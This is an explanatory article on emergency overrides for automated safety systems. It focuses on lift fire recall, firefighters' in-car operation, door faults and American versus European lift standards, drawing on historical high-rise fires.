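# Emergency overrides in automated safety-critical systems: how fire, police and medical services take control

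## What an emergency override is and why responders need one

An emergency override is a control that lets an authorised person replace a machine's automatic decisions with their own during an emergency. A large building may contain several, such as a key switch that gives a firefighter control of a lift, a panel that starts or stops smoke fans, and a release for electrically locked doors. Responders now need overrides for driverless cars too. These controls are for authorised responders, meaning firefighters, police officers, paramedics and other officials with permission to use them.

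Lifts show why responders need emergency overrides. On 5 August 1970, fire broke out on the 33rd floor of One New York Plaza, a 50-storey office tower completed the year before. Two civilian employees took a lift full of firefighters to the 32nd floor, then pressed the button for the lobby, but the lift took them to the fire instead. According to *High-Rise Firefighting Lessons Learned*, in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, a blast of heat and heavy smoke hit them when they arrived. They managed to close the door and got out at the 36th floor, where firefighters resuscitated them. The fire killed two people and injured 35, according to Great Big City's local-history page *August 5, 1970 in New York history*.

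The lift's controller was probably working normally. In normal service a lift travels to any floor where a call has been registered, and a fire can register one. *Elevator dangers*, by Vincent Dunn, a retired deputy chief of the New York fire department, explains that heat can do this by melting a mechanical call button and its wiring. Dense smoke can set off a touch-sensitive button by completing the electrical circuit to the ground that a finger normally completes. In either case the controller responds as if a passenger were waiting on the burning floor.

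*Presently, Elevators Are Not Safe in Fire Emergencies*, by Sumka, an engineer at Westinghouse Elevator, lists four ways a lift can deliver people to a fire. A passenger presses the button for that floor; somebody on the floor presses the call button; heat deforms the button or wiring; or the car reverses direction there while serving calls normally. Only the third involves damage. *In Consideration of Elevators as Part of a Building Evacuation Scheme* (Favro, 1995) describes five hotel guests in New Orleans who took the lift after the front desk warned them of a fire higher up. The car went down two floors, reversed and climbed to the fire, where the doors opened and all five died.

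### Four things an override can do

An override may stop the equipment, send it to a safe place, release or open it so that people can get out, or put it under direct human command. The 2007 edition of the American lift code, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2007), provides for most of these in a single car. A switch in the car lets the firefighter cut power to the motor and brake. A key switch in the lobby brings the cars to a set floor, which is known as recall. Another key inside the car lets the firefighter choose the floor and work the doors.

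Freeing passengers trapped in a lift is a separate task from firefighters' operation of the lift, and it has its own tools. ASME's *Guide for Emergency Personnel* (2015) covers the two tasks in separate parts. A crew helping people out of a stalled lift car needs the car to stay still, so it has no use for a floor button.

Recall also demands less attention than direct command. It takes one decision, after which the machine does the rest automatically, while direct command needs a competent person at the controls for as long as it lasts. Most of the argument about overrides is therefore about direct command.

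### Why an emergency stop is not enough

An emergency stop, such as the familiar red button on a factory machine, is simpler than an override. Anyone nearby may use it to halt dangerous motion, but it gives them no power to direct the machine afterwards. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out the design rules. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and take priority over every other function of the machine, without impairing protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must hold until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

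Another of ISO's rules shows how much an emergency stop differs from an override. Designers must ensure that a person deciding whether to press the button does not need to consider what will happen next. That makes sense for a press or a conveyor, which is nearly always safer when still. It makes much less sense where stopping can itself hurt people, and the standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

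The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories, which Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, a help page from a maker of motor drives, describes in plain terms:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, and the motor coasts down or a mechanical device halts it.
- Category 1 slows the motor under control and cuts the power when it reaches a standstill.
- Category 2 slows the motor under control and leaves the power on, with all control functions still active.

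The earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), allowed only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which leave a motor without power. But a responder who has to move people or equipment needs the machine powered and able to take new commands.

Stopping can be the wrong response. A lift that halts between floors traps its passengers, possibly in a smoky shaft, and a driverless car that halts in the road can block an ambulance. Leihbacher notes in *Elevators 101*, a guide for fire crews, that many chief officers routinely order a building's main electrical panel shut down, which may also stop the lifts.

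Fire pumps are a clear example. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the British edition of IEC 60204-1, requires protection against overheating for every motor rated above half a kilowatt. Stopping the motor automatically can be unacceptable, as with a fire pump, because losing water during a fire is worse than ruining a motor. In such cases, the standard instead requires a warning signal to which an operator can respond.

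During recall, the ASME lift code requires the stop switches inside a moving car to be disabled immediately, so that a frightened passenger cannot strand it on the way to safety. A firefighter who later takes control of the car, and is more likely to know what stopping it will do, has a working stop switch.

### The case for direct control

Responders often know things that a building's sensors have not detected. In *Status of the Use of Elevators in Fires*, Bukowski of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains that only smoke detectors in lift lobbies and machine rooms are meant to trigger recall. Lifts can therefore stay in normal service while a fire burns elsewhere on a floor. A firefighter who sees flames from the street can recall the lifts without waiting for smoke to reach a lobby. Leihbacher advises crews riding in a lift to stop every five floors and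 shine a torch up the shaft to look for smoke.

Sometimes a building's sensors provide better information than responders have. A caller may have reported the wrong floor, and a crew counting floors will get the wrong number if the building skips the 13th floor or leaves its mezzanine unnumbered. Leihbacher therefore tells crews to check the alarm panel in the lobby, assume that the fire is on the lowest floor with an active smoke detector, and get out of the lift at least two floors below that. Responders' local knowledge is a good reason to give them control, provided they also get the sensor readings.

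A fire also changes the purpose of a lift. NIST has described a plan for total evacuation in which lifts would empty the highest floors first and work downwards. Pressing a call button would register that people were waiting but would not change the sequence, and one lift would serve only firefighters. This is almost the opposite of normal service. But engineers can program the sequence in advance and leave the controller to run it, so a new goal is a clearer reason for a new automatic mode than for manual control. Someone still has to decide that the goal has changed. In the planning that Bukowski describes, the incident commander, the officer in charge of the scene, decides whether to evacuate the whole building.

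Overrides are also needed because that officer has legal authority over the emergency and responsibility for how it ends, and so needs a way to control the building's equipment. But an override may give control to the wrong person. Leihbacher begins with an engine company that the chief has ordered up to a fire on the 22nd floor, where the first crews urgently want a second hose. The lift is at the 20th floor, and neither the lobby key nor the call button will bring it down, because the earlier crew left it unattended with its switch in the firefighter's position or on "hold". For the chief's authority to extend to the lift in practice, responders need a chain of command for overrides, including a rule about who stays with the lift, as well as a key for whoever arrives first.

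The argument from design assumptions is stronger. Some lifts in the 1970s had light beams across the doorway, which kept the doors from closing on a passenger. Smoke also blocked the beams, and Bukowski reports that the doors then stayed open and the car could not leave the fire floor. A person standing in the car can tell smoke from a passenger. Other conditions can disable a lift even when a person controls it. Sumka describes a high wind that blew out a revolving door at street level. Air rushing into the shaft kept the ground-floor doors of eight lifts from closing, and the whole bank went out of service. Water can also make a lift's brakes slip.

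Responders also need an override to save time, mainly when the fire is high in a building. According to Leihbacher, many fire departments tell crews to walk if the fire is below the sixth floor; higher up, fatigue and delay start to matter. In September 2025 firefighters reached a 20-storey building in East Harlem, New York, to find one lift out of order and the other not working properly, and had to carry heavy equipment up the stairs. A 72-year-old woman who lived on the 19th floor died. Elevator World's *Nonfunctional Elevators Impede Responders in Fatal NYC Fire* (2025) reports a resident's view that crews could have reached people faster with working lifts. Whether that would have saved her is unknown. An override would not have helped, because it can save time only on a working lift.

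The 1974 fire in the Joelma Building in São Paulo is perhaps the best evidence for human judgement in operating lifts. Of the 601 employees inside, 179 died, and about 300 of the 422 survivors escaped by lift. Sumka credits the lift operators, who ran the cars express and stopped only at the floors where they were needed, and also the luck that the fire did not cut the power early on. One fire cannot show how much the operators contributed, but it does show that lifts under human direction can evacuate many people before smoke and heat disable the lifts.

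### What can go wrong when people take over

People make mistakes under stress. Favro cites Keating and Loftus, who found that anxiety narrows attention to the most obvious features of a scene, so people miss cues they would normally notice. He applies this finding to occupants looking for a way out. Training presumably protects firefighters to some degree, but leaving a lift switched to "hold" while hurrying towards a fire looks like the same kind of mistake.

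Taking manual control can also create false confidence. Favro recounts how a New York crew took a lift under manual control towards the 18th floor, two floors below a fire. The lift passed the 18th floor and opened at the 20th, where the doors stayed open long enough for the fire to kill all of the firefighters, then closed and the lift returned to the lobby. The Los Angeles Times' *Firefighters Almost Incinerated When Trapped in Elevator* reports a similar incident in a downtown skyscraper, where five firefighters survived because one of them held the doors shut by force.

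Leihbacher cites a study by the New York fire department's Fire Prevention Bureau, which found that lift overrides failed or malfunctioned at a third of the city's major high-rise fires in the 1990s. The figure comes without a comparison to lifts left in automatic service, which had carried people to fires even when working normally. It is a good reason to maintain the overrides and to take the stairs when they are adequate, but a weak reason to leave the automatic controller in charge.

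The strongest objection to overrides is that they can remove a protection that was needed. When a firefighter takes control of an elevator car, the ASME code requires every device that would reopen the doors to be disabled, except the "open" button, and permits the doors to close at full speed. Smoke in the light beam then can't reopen the doors, but no sensor will reopen them for a colleague standing in the way either. The code relies on the firefighter instead, who must keep a button pressed to move the doors. If the firefighter lets go too early, sliding doors return to where they started.

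Some lobby switches have a "bypass" position with fewer safeguards. Leihbacher explains that it returns the lifts to normal service even if the smoke alarm has not reset, which is useful when only leftover smoke remains. If the fire is still burning, using the bypass recreates the conditions of One New York Plaza. The switch in ASME's 2007 text has no bypass position, and nobody can use it to end recall while a fire detector is still active. This delays the lifts' return to service somewhat, which seems acceptable once the emergency is over.

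### Rule-based and learned controllers

The automatic lifts in these accounts have rule-based controllers, which means that engineers wrote their behaviour as explicit conditions and actions. For example, if there is a call at a floor ahead of the car, the car stops there and opens its doors. Anyone reading this rule can see the defect that mattered in 1970, which is that its condition does not include fire. Engineers could fix this by adding a higher-priority rule that cancels all calls and sends the cars to a set floor when there is smoke in a lift lobby.

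A learned controller gets its behaviour wholly or partly from a model trained on data or by trial and error. Suppose engineers train a model to choose which car in a bank of lifts should answer each call. They run it through many simulated working days and adjust it to favour choices that shorten the wait. The finished model is a large set of numbers used to calculate which car to send, based on the calls and car positions. It might send empty cars to the busiest floors before the morning rush, even though nobody wrote a rule for this.

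A learned controller might also do something dangerous in a fire. If its training simulation never included one, the controller would treat a false call from a smoky 33rd floor as ordinary demand, just as the rules did in 1970. Engineers could not find the fault by reading the code. They would have to find it by testing, and they could test only the fires they had thought of. The argument from design assumptions is therefore stronger for a learned controller, because its designers cannot list all the assumptions it picked up in training.

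## Recalling lifts when a fire is detected

According to ASME's guide for emergency personnel, the American lift code added a rule in 1973 for cancelling every call and sending the lifts to a designated recall floor. This was about three years after the fire at One New York Plaza. The rule, then numbered 211.3, covered lifts that served at least three landings or travelled 25 feet (7.6 metres) or more. It required smoke detectors in the lift lobbies and a three-position key switch in the main lobby. When a detector sensed smoke or somebody turned the key to "on", all the cars returned to the recall floor, opened their doors and shut down.

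The rule probably originated in New York, though the guide does not name a fire that prompted it. Four months after the fire at One New York Plaza, a 47-storey office tower at 919 Third Avenue caught fire. Powers reported on the two fires for the New York Board of Fire Underwriters in *New York Office Building Fire* and *Office Building Fire, 919 Third Avenue, New York City* (both 1971). The fires killed five people in total and, according to Fire Engineering's *Compartmentation vs. Sprinklers*, led to Local Law 5, the city's fire safety law for high-rise buildings.

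The 1973 rule sent the cars to the main lobby even if the lobby was on fire. The 1981 edition added an alternate floor, where the cars would go if a detector in the main lobby sensed smoke. In 2000 ASME replaced the switch's "bypass" position with "reset". The "bypass" position had disabled every detector that could start a recall, but a modern fire alarm panel can disable one faulty detector and leave the rest working.

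ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2026) is the current 2025 edition of A17.1/CSA B44, the code shared by the United States and Canada. ANSI's *ASME A17.1-2025* summarises the main changes in each edition since 2016 and mentions none to recall, although a short summary could easily omit a small amendment. Section 2.27.3.1 of the 2007 edition sets out recall step by step, and ASME's guide describes nearly the same procedure for the 2010 edition.

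### What starts a recall

Under ASME's 2007 text, only a recall key switch or a fire detector in certain places can start a recall. The main switch, with positions "reset", "off" and "on", is on the designated floor, usually the lobby, within sight of the lifts it controls. New York City's amendments to the 1996 code define the designated floor as the street floor or another level that best serves firefighting or rescue. A building may also have a second switch at its fire control station, with only "off" and "on".

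The detectors are on each floor that the lift serves, in the machine room, and in the shaft if the shaft has sprinklers. The first one to operate determines where the cars go. A detector on a floor or in the machine room sends them to the designated floor. If that detector is itself on the designated floor, the cars go to the alternate floor, which is typically another level with a way out to the street. If the first detector is in the shaft, at or below the lower of these two floors, the cars go to the higher one.

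Detectors that operate later do not change the destination. ASME's reason is that smoke spreads, so a later alarm shows where the smoke has gone but is weak evidence of where the fire started. This is sensible, but if smoke from a lobby fire reached an upstairs detector first, the cars would go to the lobby. Under the 2007 text, firefighters can bring cars from the alternate floor to the designated floor, but they have no switch to do the reverse.

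Each group of lifts has its own switch, so turning one key may not recall every lift in the building. The guide also suggests using recall to secure lifts during a bomb scare, a chemical hazard or an approaching hurricane.

### What the cars do

As soon as recall starts, the call buttons in the cars and on the landings stop working and the controller drops all existing calls. A car already travelling towards the recall floor continues there without stopping. A car travelling away from that floor stops at or before the next available landing and reverses, keeping its doors closed because nobody has checked that landing for fire.

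If a car is standing at another floor with its automatic doors open, the doors close and the car leaves at once. If the doors are manual, a light and a buzzer signal the people inside to close them, and the car stays until they do. At the recall floor, power-operated doors open and stay open.

The whole procedure reduces to a few states:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | Someone turns a recall switch to "on", or the first detector operates on an ordinary floor | Recall to designated floor |
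| Normal service | The first detector operates on the designated floor | Recall to alternate floor |
| Recall to either floor | Another detector operates | No change |
| Recall to alternate floor | A firefighter turns the recall switch to "on" (both switches, if there are two) | Recall to designated floor |
| Parked at recall floor | A firefighter turns the key inside the car to "on" | In-car operation (Phase II) |
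| Parked at recall floor | All detectors are clear, any second switch is "off", and someone turns the main switch to "reset" and then "off" | Normal service |

Consider a ten-storey building whose designated floor is the lobby, on floor 1. The alternate floor is floor 2, which has its own stairs to the street. A smoke detector in the lobby is the first to operate, while three cars are in different positions:

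- Car A is coming down from floor 8 to the lobby and has just passed floor 5. It continues downwards but stops at floor 2, where its doors open.
- Car B is standing in the lobby with its doors open. It closes them and goes up to floor 2, along with anyone who has already stepped inside.
- Car C is going up from floor 3 to floor 9 and is too close to floor 6 to stop there. It stops at floor 7 with its doors closed, reverses, and travels nonstop to floor 2.

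If smoke then reaches a detector on floor 2, all three cars stay where they are. Firefighters who find the lobby safe can bring the cars down by turning the recall switch to "on".

If somebody had turned the lobby switch to "on" before the detector operated, all three cars would have gone to the lobby, and the lobby detector would not have diverted them. Under the code, a person's choice of floor therefore takes priority over a detector's signal. That is reasonable when the person has seen where the fire is, but risky when they turned the key as a precaution and the fire is in the lobby.

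### Which protections recall overrides

Recall immediately disables the stop switches in a moving car, but in a standing car the stop switches and the "door open" button work until the car leaves the landing. A passenger in Car B could therefore still get out in the lobby, or hold the car there by keeping the button pressed.

The lift immediately disables door sensors that smoke or flame can affect, such as light beams. The code lets mechanical sensors keep working, such as an edge that reopens the door when it touches somebody. Sliding doors must also follow the code's usual rules for closing.

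Other protections stay in force during recall, mainly those for people working on the lift. The stop switches that the code requires out of passengers' reach, such as the one in the pit, still work. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Promulgation Details for 1 RCNY 3610-03* (2022) includes a 2015 rule under which inspection mode takes precedence over both recall and in-car operation. A mechanic in inspection mode may be standing on the roof of the car, where an unexpected movement could be fatal. An alarm sounds where the mechanic is working, and they decide when to release the car.

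When a fire is detected, a hospital lift in its special service mode stays under the control of its operator, who may be moving a patient. A light and a buzzer warn the operator. An attendant running an ordinary lift has less control. If the car is parked away from the recall floor, it waits between 10 and 30 seconds and then goes there automatically.

Load-measuring devices create a more difficult conflict. New York requires passenger lifts to detect an overload, reopen their doors and keep them open. This protects passengers in normal use, but if too many people crowd into a car on a burning floor, it keeps the car there with its doors open to the smoke.

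ASME's 2007 text prohibits load-measuring devices from preventing recall at or below the capacity and loading that the code requires the lift to handle, so a device could still prevent the recall of a car carrying more. New York City's *Emergency operation and signaling devices* removes that limit from the 2013 edition. Since November 2022, no load-measuring device in a lift covered by the city's rule may prevent recall at any load, and the overload requirement has an exception for firefighters' operation.

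New York's version seems better. The city's rules also cover how lifts must operate at up to 25 per cent above their rated load, so moving a slightly overcrowded car is probably much less dangerous than leaving it at a fire. This argument is weaker for a grossly overloaded car, but it would be hard to fit that many people into most lifts.

Recall also takes lifts away from people who can't use the stairs. New York's 2015 rule addressed this with an evacuation mode for buildings that had lifts intended for evacuation. A detector that did not trigger recall could start this mode. The lifts then served only the floor with the alarm and the floors directly above and below it, and carried people only to the designated floor.

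Recall ranked above this evacuation mode in the priority order, the fixed ranking that determines which of the conflicting commands reaches the equipment. But each car had its own recall switch, so firefighters could take control of one and leave the others evacuating people. The city replaced the rule with a new building code in 2022.

### The European approach

EN 81-73, the European standard for ordinary lifts, requires a lift that receives a recall signal to return to a designated landing, let its passengers out and leave normal service. Firefighters can then check that nobody is trapped inside, but the standard gives them no control of the lift and no key for driving it back up. The 2020 edition, *Safety rules for the construction and installation of lifts*, published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), has the same technical requirements as the 2016 edition.

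European firefighters use a separate type of lift. *Identifying lifts for fire service use/ evacuation lift types* (2021), from LEIA, the trade association for Britain's lift industry, divides lifts into those for the fire service, those for evacuating disabled people, and those that go out of service in a fire. EN 81-73 covers only the last group. Modern firefighters lifts have their own standard, which requires added protection as well as controls.

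In North America, almost every automatic lift has both recall and in-car operation. This gives a crew more lifts to choose from, but ASME warns that few are protected against smoke, water or fire. The European approach restricts firefighters to fewer, better-protected lifts. It is probably safer where a building has a working firefighters lift, but a disadvantage where there is none or it has broken down.

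The two approaches also differ in how they choose the landing. ASME's code specifies a designated and an alternate floor, and which detectors send cars to each. CEN allows one or more designated landings, each with its own signal to the lift, and the choice depends on the building's evacuation strategy. In both, the first signal determines the landing. Under the European standard, however, the lift ignores all other recall signals until someone resets the first. This includes the signal from a manual recall switch, so turning that switch can't redirect a car that a detector has already sent elsewhere.

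CEN also requires the recall connection to be fail-safe, meaning that losing the signal puts the equipment in the state its designers judged safest. If the connection between the recall system and the lift breaks, the lift recalls itself. A damaged cable may therefore take a lift out of service when there is no fire, but it can't disable the recall unnoticed.

In Europe, a recall signal must not restart a lift that has stopped because of a fault, or override a lift's electrical safety devices, inspection mode or earthquake mode. Fire crews in Phoenix, Arizona, by contrast, use recall to free trapped passengers. Phoenix Fire Department's *Stalled Elevator Operations* (2024) tells them to turn the recall switch to "on" first, and to send a team to reset the power if that fails. This may get people out within a minute or so, but the crew is trying to move the car before anyone knows why it stopped.

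The European and American codes also differ on door sensors. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the 2016 revision of EN 81-73 allows a lift to disable its door safety devices if the doors have not closed after a delay. Under the American code, the lift disables smoke-sensitive devices immediately. The European rule gives a person in the doorway more time to get clear, but smoke blocking a sensor's light beam can keep the car at the fire for longer.

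European designers can also choose whether a recalled lift parks with its doors open or closed. Open doors make it easy to see that the car is empty. But LEIA (2022) points out that they defeat any smoke-resistant measures on the landing doors, so smoke can pass between the shaft and the exit floor. New York's 2015 rule set a compromise for lifts in its evacuation scheme that had shafts pressurised to keep smoke out. A recalled car closed its doors after 15 seconds, and pressing the call button in the lobby reopened the doors of all the recalled cars for 30 to 45 seconds, long enough for a firefighter to look inside.

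## Operating a lift by hand during a fire

A recalled lift waits with its doors open until a firefighter takes control of it from inside the car. The American lift code calls this Phase II, or in-car operation. During this phase, the call buttons on the landings still don't work.

### From taking control to handback

In this example, a crew plans to take a lift to floor 10 of an office tower and climb the last two floors to a fire on floor 12. The steps here follow the 2007 text of the ASME code.

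A firefighter first unlocks a small panel in the car with the same key that works the switch inside. The switch can be set to "off", "hold" or "on". The "on" position works only after recall has brought the car to the recall floor, so nobody can take over a car still in normal service.

The firefighter presses the button for floor 10, then holds the "close" button until the doors shut, and the car sets off. Every floor button must work without a key, card or special knowledge, so a tenant's card reader can't keep the crew off a floor. If the firefighter has pressed both 8 and 10, the car stops at 8 and cancels the call to 10, so someone has to press 10 again to continue.

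If the crew hears by radio on the way up that smoke has reached floor 10, a firefighter can press "call cancel". This erases all calls and stops the car at or before the next available landing, where the firefighter can choose a different floor. The stop switch also erases the calls, but it halts the car wherever it is. When the switch is returned to "run", the car stays there until somebody chooses a floor, though it may move slightly to level itself with a landing.

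Cancelling works differently on some lifts. The *Firefighters' Emergency Operation Checklist* from TSSA, Ontario's safety regulator, lists three methods: pressing the cancel button, turning the key briefly to "hold", or, if the switch has no "hold" position, briefly to "off". On a lift that follows the 2007 code, turning the key to "off" with the doors closed sends the car back to the recall floor, so a crew that learned on one kind of lift could easily make a mistake on another.

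At floor 10 the car stops with its doors closed. Once the firefighter has opened them fully, the position of the switch determines what happens to the car:

- At "on", the key can't come out of the switch, and anyone who steps into the car can drive it away.
- At "hold", the car stays with its doors open, and the "close" button and floor buttons stop working. The firefighter can take the key.
- At "off", the doors close by themselves and the car returns to the recall floor. Turning the switch back before the doors have closed reopens them.

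In Leihbacher's case of the lift left at the 20th floor, turning the switch to "off" would have sent it down to the engine company in the lobby, but the first crew would have lost their quickest way out. Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Designers' guide to firefighting operations* (2021) describes a better arrangement, in which the officer in charge assigns one firefighter to operate the lift at all times. This takes a firefighter away from other work, but the lift can go back for the next crew and still return for the first.

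Under the ASME code, a lift returns from manual to automatic control in two steps. The firefighter brings the car to the designated floor, opens the doors and turns the car switch to "off", which ends in-car operation. The car then stays under recall until someone resets the lobby switch.

In-car operation has no time limit and a power failure doesn't end it, so a car can't return to passenger service if the electricity goes off and comes back while a crew is upstairs. The disadvantage is that a lift left on "hold" stays where it is until somebody climbs to it with a key.

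### Why the doors open only under continuous pressure

When a car arrives at a landing, the crew can't see what is behind the doors. The doors open only while the firefighter presses the "open" button, and they close again if the firefighter lets go before they are fully open. This lets the firefighter look at the landing and retreat from smoke or flames. Fire and Emergency New Zealand calls this "glimpse" control. Chris Towski, a Massachusetts fire lieutenant, calls it "peek-a-boo" in a Firehouse article of the same name.

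Letting go is a good way to trigger the retreat because it requires very little thought and no second button. A firefighter who flinches from the heat or falls will probably let go anyway.

The rule guards against accidents like the one Favro recounts, in which a lift carried a New York crew past their floor and opened at the fire. If the lift had had working continuous-pressure doors, it might still have gone to the wrong floor, but the doors would have stayed shut until somebody pressed the button.

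The firefighter has only a few seconds to react while the doors open. Once fully open, they stay open until the firefighter holds down the "close" button. If the firefighter releases it before the doors have closed, sliding doors reopen, which delays a retreat but protects anyone in the doorway.

One clause in ASME's 2007 text weakens this protection. It applies when the normal, emergency and standby supplies have all failed and the lift's reserve power is too low to reach every landing. The car then moves to the closest landing it can reach and opens its doors, which begin to close again within 15 seconds. This keeps the crew from being stuck between floors, but they do not choose the landing or when the doors open. If the closest landing is on the fire floor, the lift could expose them to the fire without anyone pressing a button.

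### Door faults

IUEC's *Phase II Emergency In-Car Operation*, an alert from the North American lift workers' union, describes a fault that prevents a firefighter from retreating by releasing the "open" button. The fault occurs when a car in Phase II arrives at a floor with its doors closed and someone turns the car's ordinary stop switch, which is separate from the one on the firefighter's panel, to "stop". If the firefighter then presses "open" and lets go early, the doors keep moving until they are fully open.

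A firefighter who saw flames through the gap would have to stand there until the doors had fully opened before closing them. The alert names one Otis controller and reports the same fault, which breaches the code, in other manufacturers' equipment.

Towski describes a second fault with the same cause, in which the doors do not open at all. The crew would be trapped in the car at the landing, unable to reach the people they came for or to escape if smoke entered the shaft. Nearly 7,000 of about 40,000 lifts in Massachusetts had one of the two faults, and other states also reported these faults.

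A crew would meet one of these faults only if somebody had used the ordinary stop switch. Most of these switches need a key or are behind a locked panel, but some older cars may have a toggle or a push-pull button that anyone can reach. Towski says that if this is the only stop switch in the car, it must work the same way as the one on a firefighter's panel.

Some lifts needed only new software, while others needed new switches or wiring. On some lifts, the repair caused another fault. If someone used the ordinary stop switch while the car was travelling, the car stalled, and only a manual reset in the machine room would free it. This is arguably worse than the original faults, because the crew can't correct it from inside the car.

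If the lift doors do not work properly, Towski advises the crew to find the ordinary stop switch and turn it off. If that fails, they can turn off Phase II, and the car should return to the floor where they boarded.

Routine checks could miss these faults. TSSA's checklist includes confirming that both door buttons need constant pressure and blocking the electronic door edge to make sure the doors keep closing, but it has no step for trying the doors with the stop switch on. IUEC therefore recommends testing this exact sequence.

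### Fire in the shaft or machine room

Phase II gives the crew control of the car, but a fire in the shaft or machine room can damage the equipment that moves it. A warning light on the car's control panel, often shaped like a firefighter's hat, stays lit throughout recall and in-car operation. Under ASME's code, the light flashes when a detector in the shaft or machine room starts a recall, but only in cars with equipment in the affected space.

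The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) explained the warning in its fire protection criteria in the late 1990s, before the lift code included it. The light would warn firefighters that the lift might not work correctly because of a fire in those areas, or might lose power because of sprinklers. The VA expected it to flash when a detector operated during Phase II. The 2007 clause, read literally, covers only a detector that starts the recall, although a crew needs the warning most when they are already in the car.

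Water can cause short circuits and make a lift's brakes slip, so the VA required heat detectors that would cut the lift's power before the sprinklers discharged. If a crew is travelling at the time, their car stops, perhaps between floors, and they can't restart it with the controls inside.

Leaving the power on might let the car move when it should not and hurt the crew, but cutting it might trap them near the fire. They have some protection because smoke detectors usually operate before heat detectors. The light should therefore start flashing while the lift still has power, so the crew can get out at the next safe landing, though they might have very little time in a fast-growing fire.

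The VA also avoided much of the conflict by leaving out shaft sprinklers where there was little to burn. It omitted the sprinkler at the top of a non-combustible shaft if the car met the lift code's flammability limits. It allowed designers to omit sprinklers from the pit, the space at the bottom of the shaft, if the shaft was enclosed and non-combustible and contained no combustible hydraulic fluid.

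Leaving out the sprinkler at the top of the shaft seems a better solution than cutting the power. However, without a sprinkler there, the fire alarm code of the time did not permit a smoke detector either, because such detectors were hard to maintain and test. The crew would therefore lose a possible source of early warning. Sprinklers in the machine room would still require a power cut-off.

New Zealand's fire service wants detectors in the shaft or machine room regardless of the sprinkler arrangements. It recommends that these detectors trigger a separate visible warning on the building's fire alarm panel, so that firefighters know the lifts are no longer safe to use.

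### Lifts built for firefighters

European firefighters lifts have more protection against these hazards. Their standard, EN 81-72, applies only if the building's design limits how much fire, heat, smoke and water can enter the shaft, and if the power supply is reliable. CEN's 2020 edition has the same technical requirements as the 2015 edition. CEN's 2001 draft of the first edition explains in detail how such a lift should work, although later editions changed some requirements.

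In the draft, the lift opens on every floor into a protected lobby, a small area with fire-resisting walls and doors. Crews set up a base in the lobby below the fire, then attack the fire from the lobby on the fire floor. The lift must keep working for two hours with smoke in the shaft. The standard no longer applies if the fire breaks into a lobby, because nobody can then guarantee that the lift will keep running.

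A moving lift can also spread smoke. Fire and Emergency New Zealand explains that the car can draw smoke into the shaft on one floor and push it out on another. Smoke can also enter the car and travel with it.

Firefighters use a lot of water, and some of it will run into the shaft. The draft requires electrical equipment within a metre of any wall with a landing door to be enclosed or otherwise protected against splashing. Equipment less than a metre above the pit floor must withstand immersion. Fire and Emergency New Zealand also recommends a drainage channel or ramp in front of each landing door. Unlike the VA's power cut-off, these measures aim to keep the lift running even when water gets in.

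The lift has two power supplies, with fire-protected cables that run separately. The backup supply must be able to move a fully loaded car from the firefighters' entrance to the furthest floor within 60 seconds. *A simple guide to the requirements for firefighting lifts*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, says this limit applies to lifts that travel up to 200 metres. In New Zealand the backup supply should last two hours, because power failures are common during large fires.

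An intercom connects the car with the firefighters' entrance and the machine room. The draft requires a built-in microphone and speaker in the car instead of a telephone handset, so the firefighter's hands are free for the door buttons. People at both ends can talk at the same time.

CEN's drafters accepted that no affordable lift could be guaranteed never to fail, so they also planned for firefighters getting trapped. A rescuer opens the landing door above the stopped car, climbs onto the car's roof, opens a trap door and lowers a ladder. Trapped firefighters can also climb out through the trap door and use the ladder to reach the lock of the landing door above. If the ladder is stored on the car, removing it prevents the lift from moving. DIN reports that the 2015 revision removed fixed ladders and rope ladders as options.

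ISO's *Fire safety on lifts* (2024) compares the rules for firefighters lifts around the world. Countries that use EN 81-72 require a protected lobby, now called a safe area, in front of the lift. Australia has not adopted the standard and does not require such a lobby. The table compares a European firefighters lift with a North American lift in Phase II under ASME's 2007 code.

| Feature | North American lift in Phase II | European firefighters lift |
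|---|---|---|
| A firefighter presses two floors | The car stops at the first one it reaches and drops the other | The second choice replaces the first* |
| Closing the doors | Hold the "close" button | Hold the "close" button or a floor button |
| Protection against water | A short circuit on the landing side must not end Phase II | Equipment in the shaft and pit must also withstand water* |
| Bringing the car back from another floor | Only a person in the car can send it back | A person at the firefighters' entrance can recall it, unless the car has its own key switch* |

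*These entries come from the 2001 draft.

The last difference matters most for the chain of command. In the draft, an officer at the entrance can turn the firefighters' switch off for up to five seconds and then on again to bring the lift back. Leihbacher's engine company would have had their lift without anyone climbing 20 floors. But the officer could also take the lift away from a crew relying on it to escape. A key switch in the car prevents this, and CEN's 2020 edition leaves the building's owner, the fire authority and the installer to negotiate whether to fit one. If a firefighter is always at the lift's controls and the intercom works, the switch in the car seems safer.

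A firefighter's switch does not make an ordinary lift suitable for use in a fire. Fire and Emergency New Zealand says that ordinary lifts with fire service control do not always respond as crews expect, and normally uses them only to carry equipment. It gives no failure rate, and New Zealand lifts follow a different standard from American ones, so this is weak evidence about Phase II in North America. LEIA warns that some older British types of lift built for firefighters no longer count as adequately protected.

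### Lifts that evacuate disabled people

A separate European standard, EN 81-76, covers lifts that evacuate disabled people. CEN published it in July 2025 to replace a technical specification from 2011, and countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by July 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2383* (2025) added it in November 2025 to the list of standards that give a presumption of conformity with European lift law. In its *Evacuation Lift Guidance* (2025), updated in January 2026, LEIA did not expect manufacturers to have fully detailed designs before the end of 2026.

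The standard has three modes, and a lift must have at least one:

- In automatic evacuation, people call the lift from the landing, and it takes them to the exit floor. They can't choose another floor.
- In driver-assisted evacuation, a person in the car operates the lift.
- In remote-assisted evacuation, a person operates it from elsewhere.

LEIA strongly discourages the remote mode because of its cost and complexity. The operator needs secure communications with the lift and a way to monitor conditions in the building.

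If the building's systems detect smoke or fire in the shaft or a safe area, they can send a signal that suspends the evacuation. The lift goes to the exit floor, lets its passengers out and stays out of service while the signal lasts. North American firefighters using Phase II get a flashing light instead and decide for themselves whether to continue. The difference is reasonable, since they have training and breathing apparatus and may have good reason to accept the risk.

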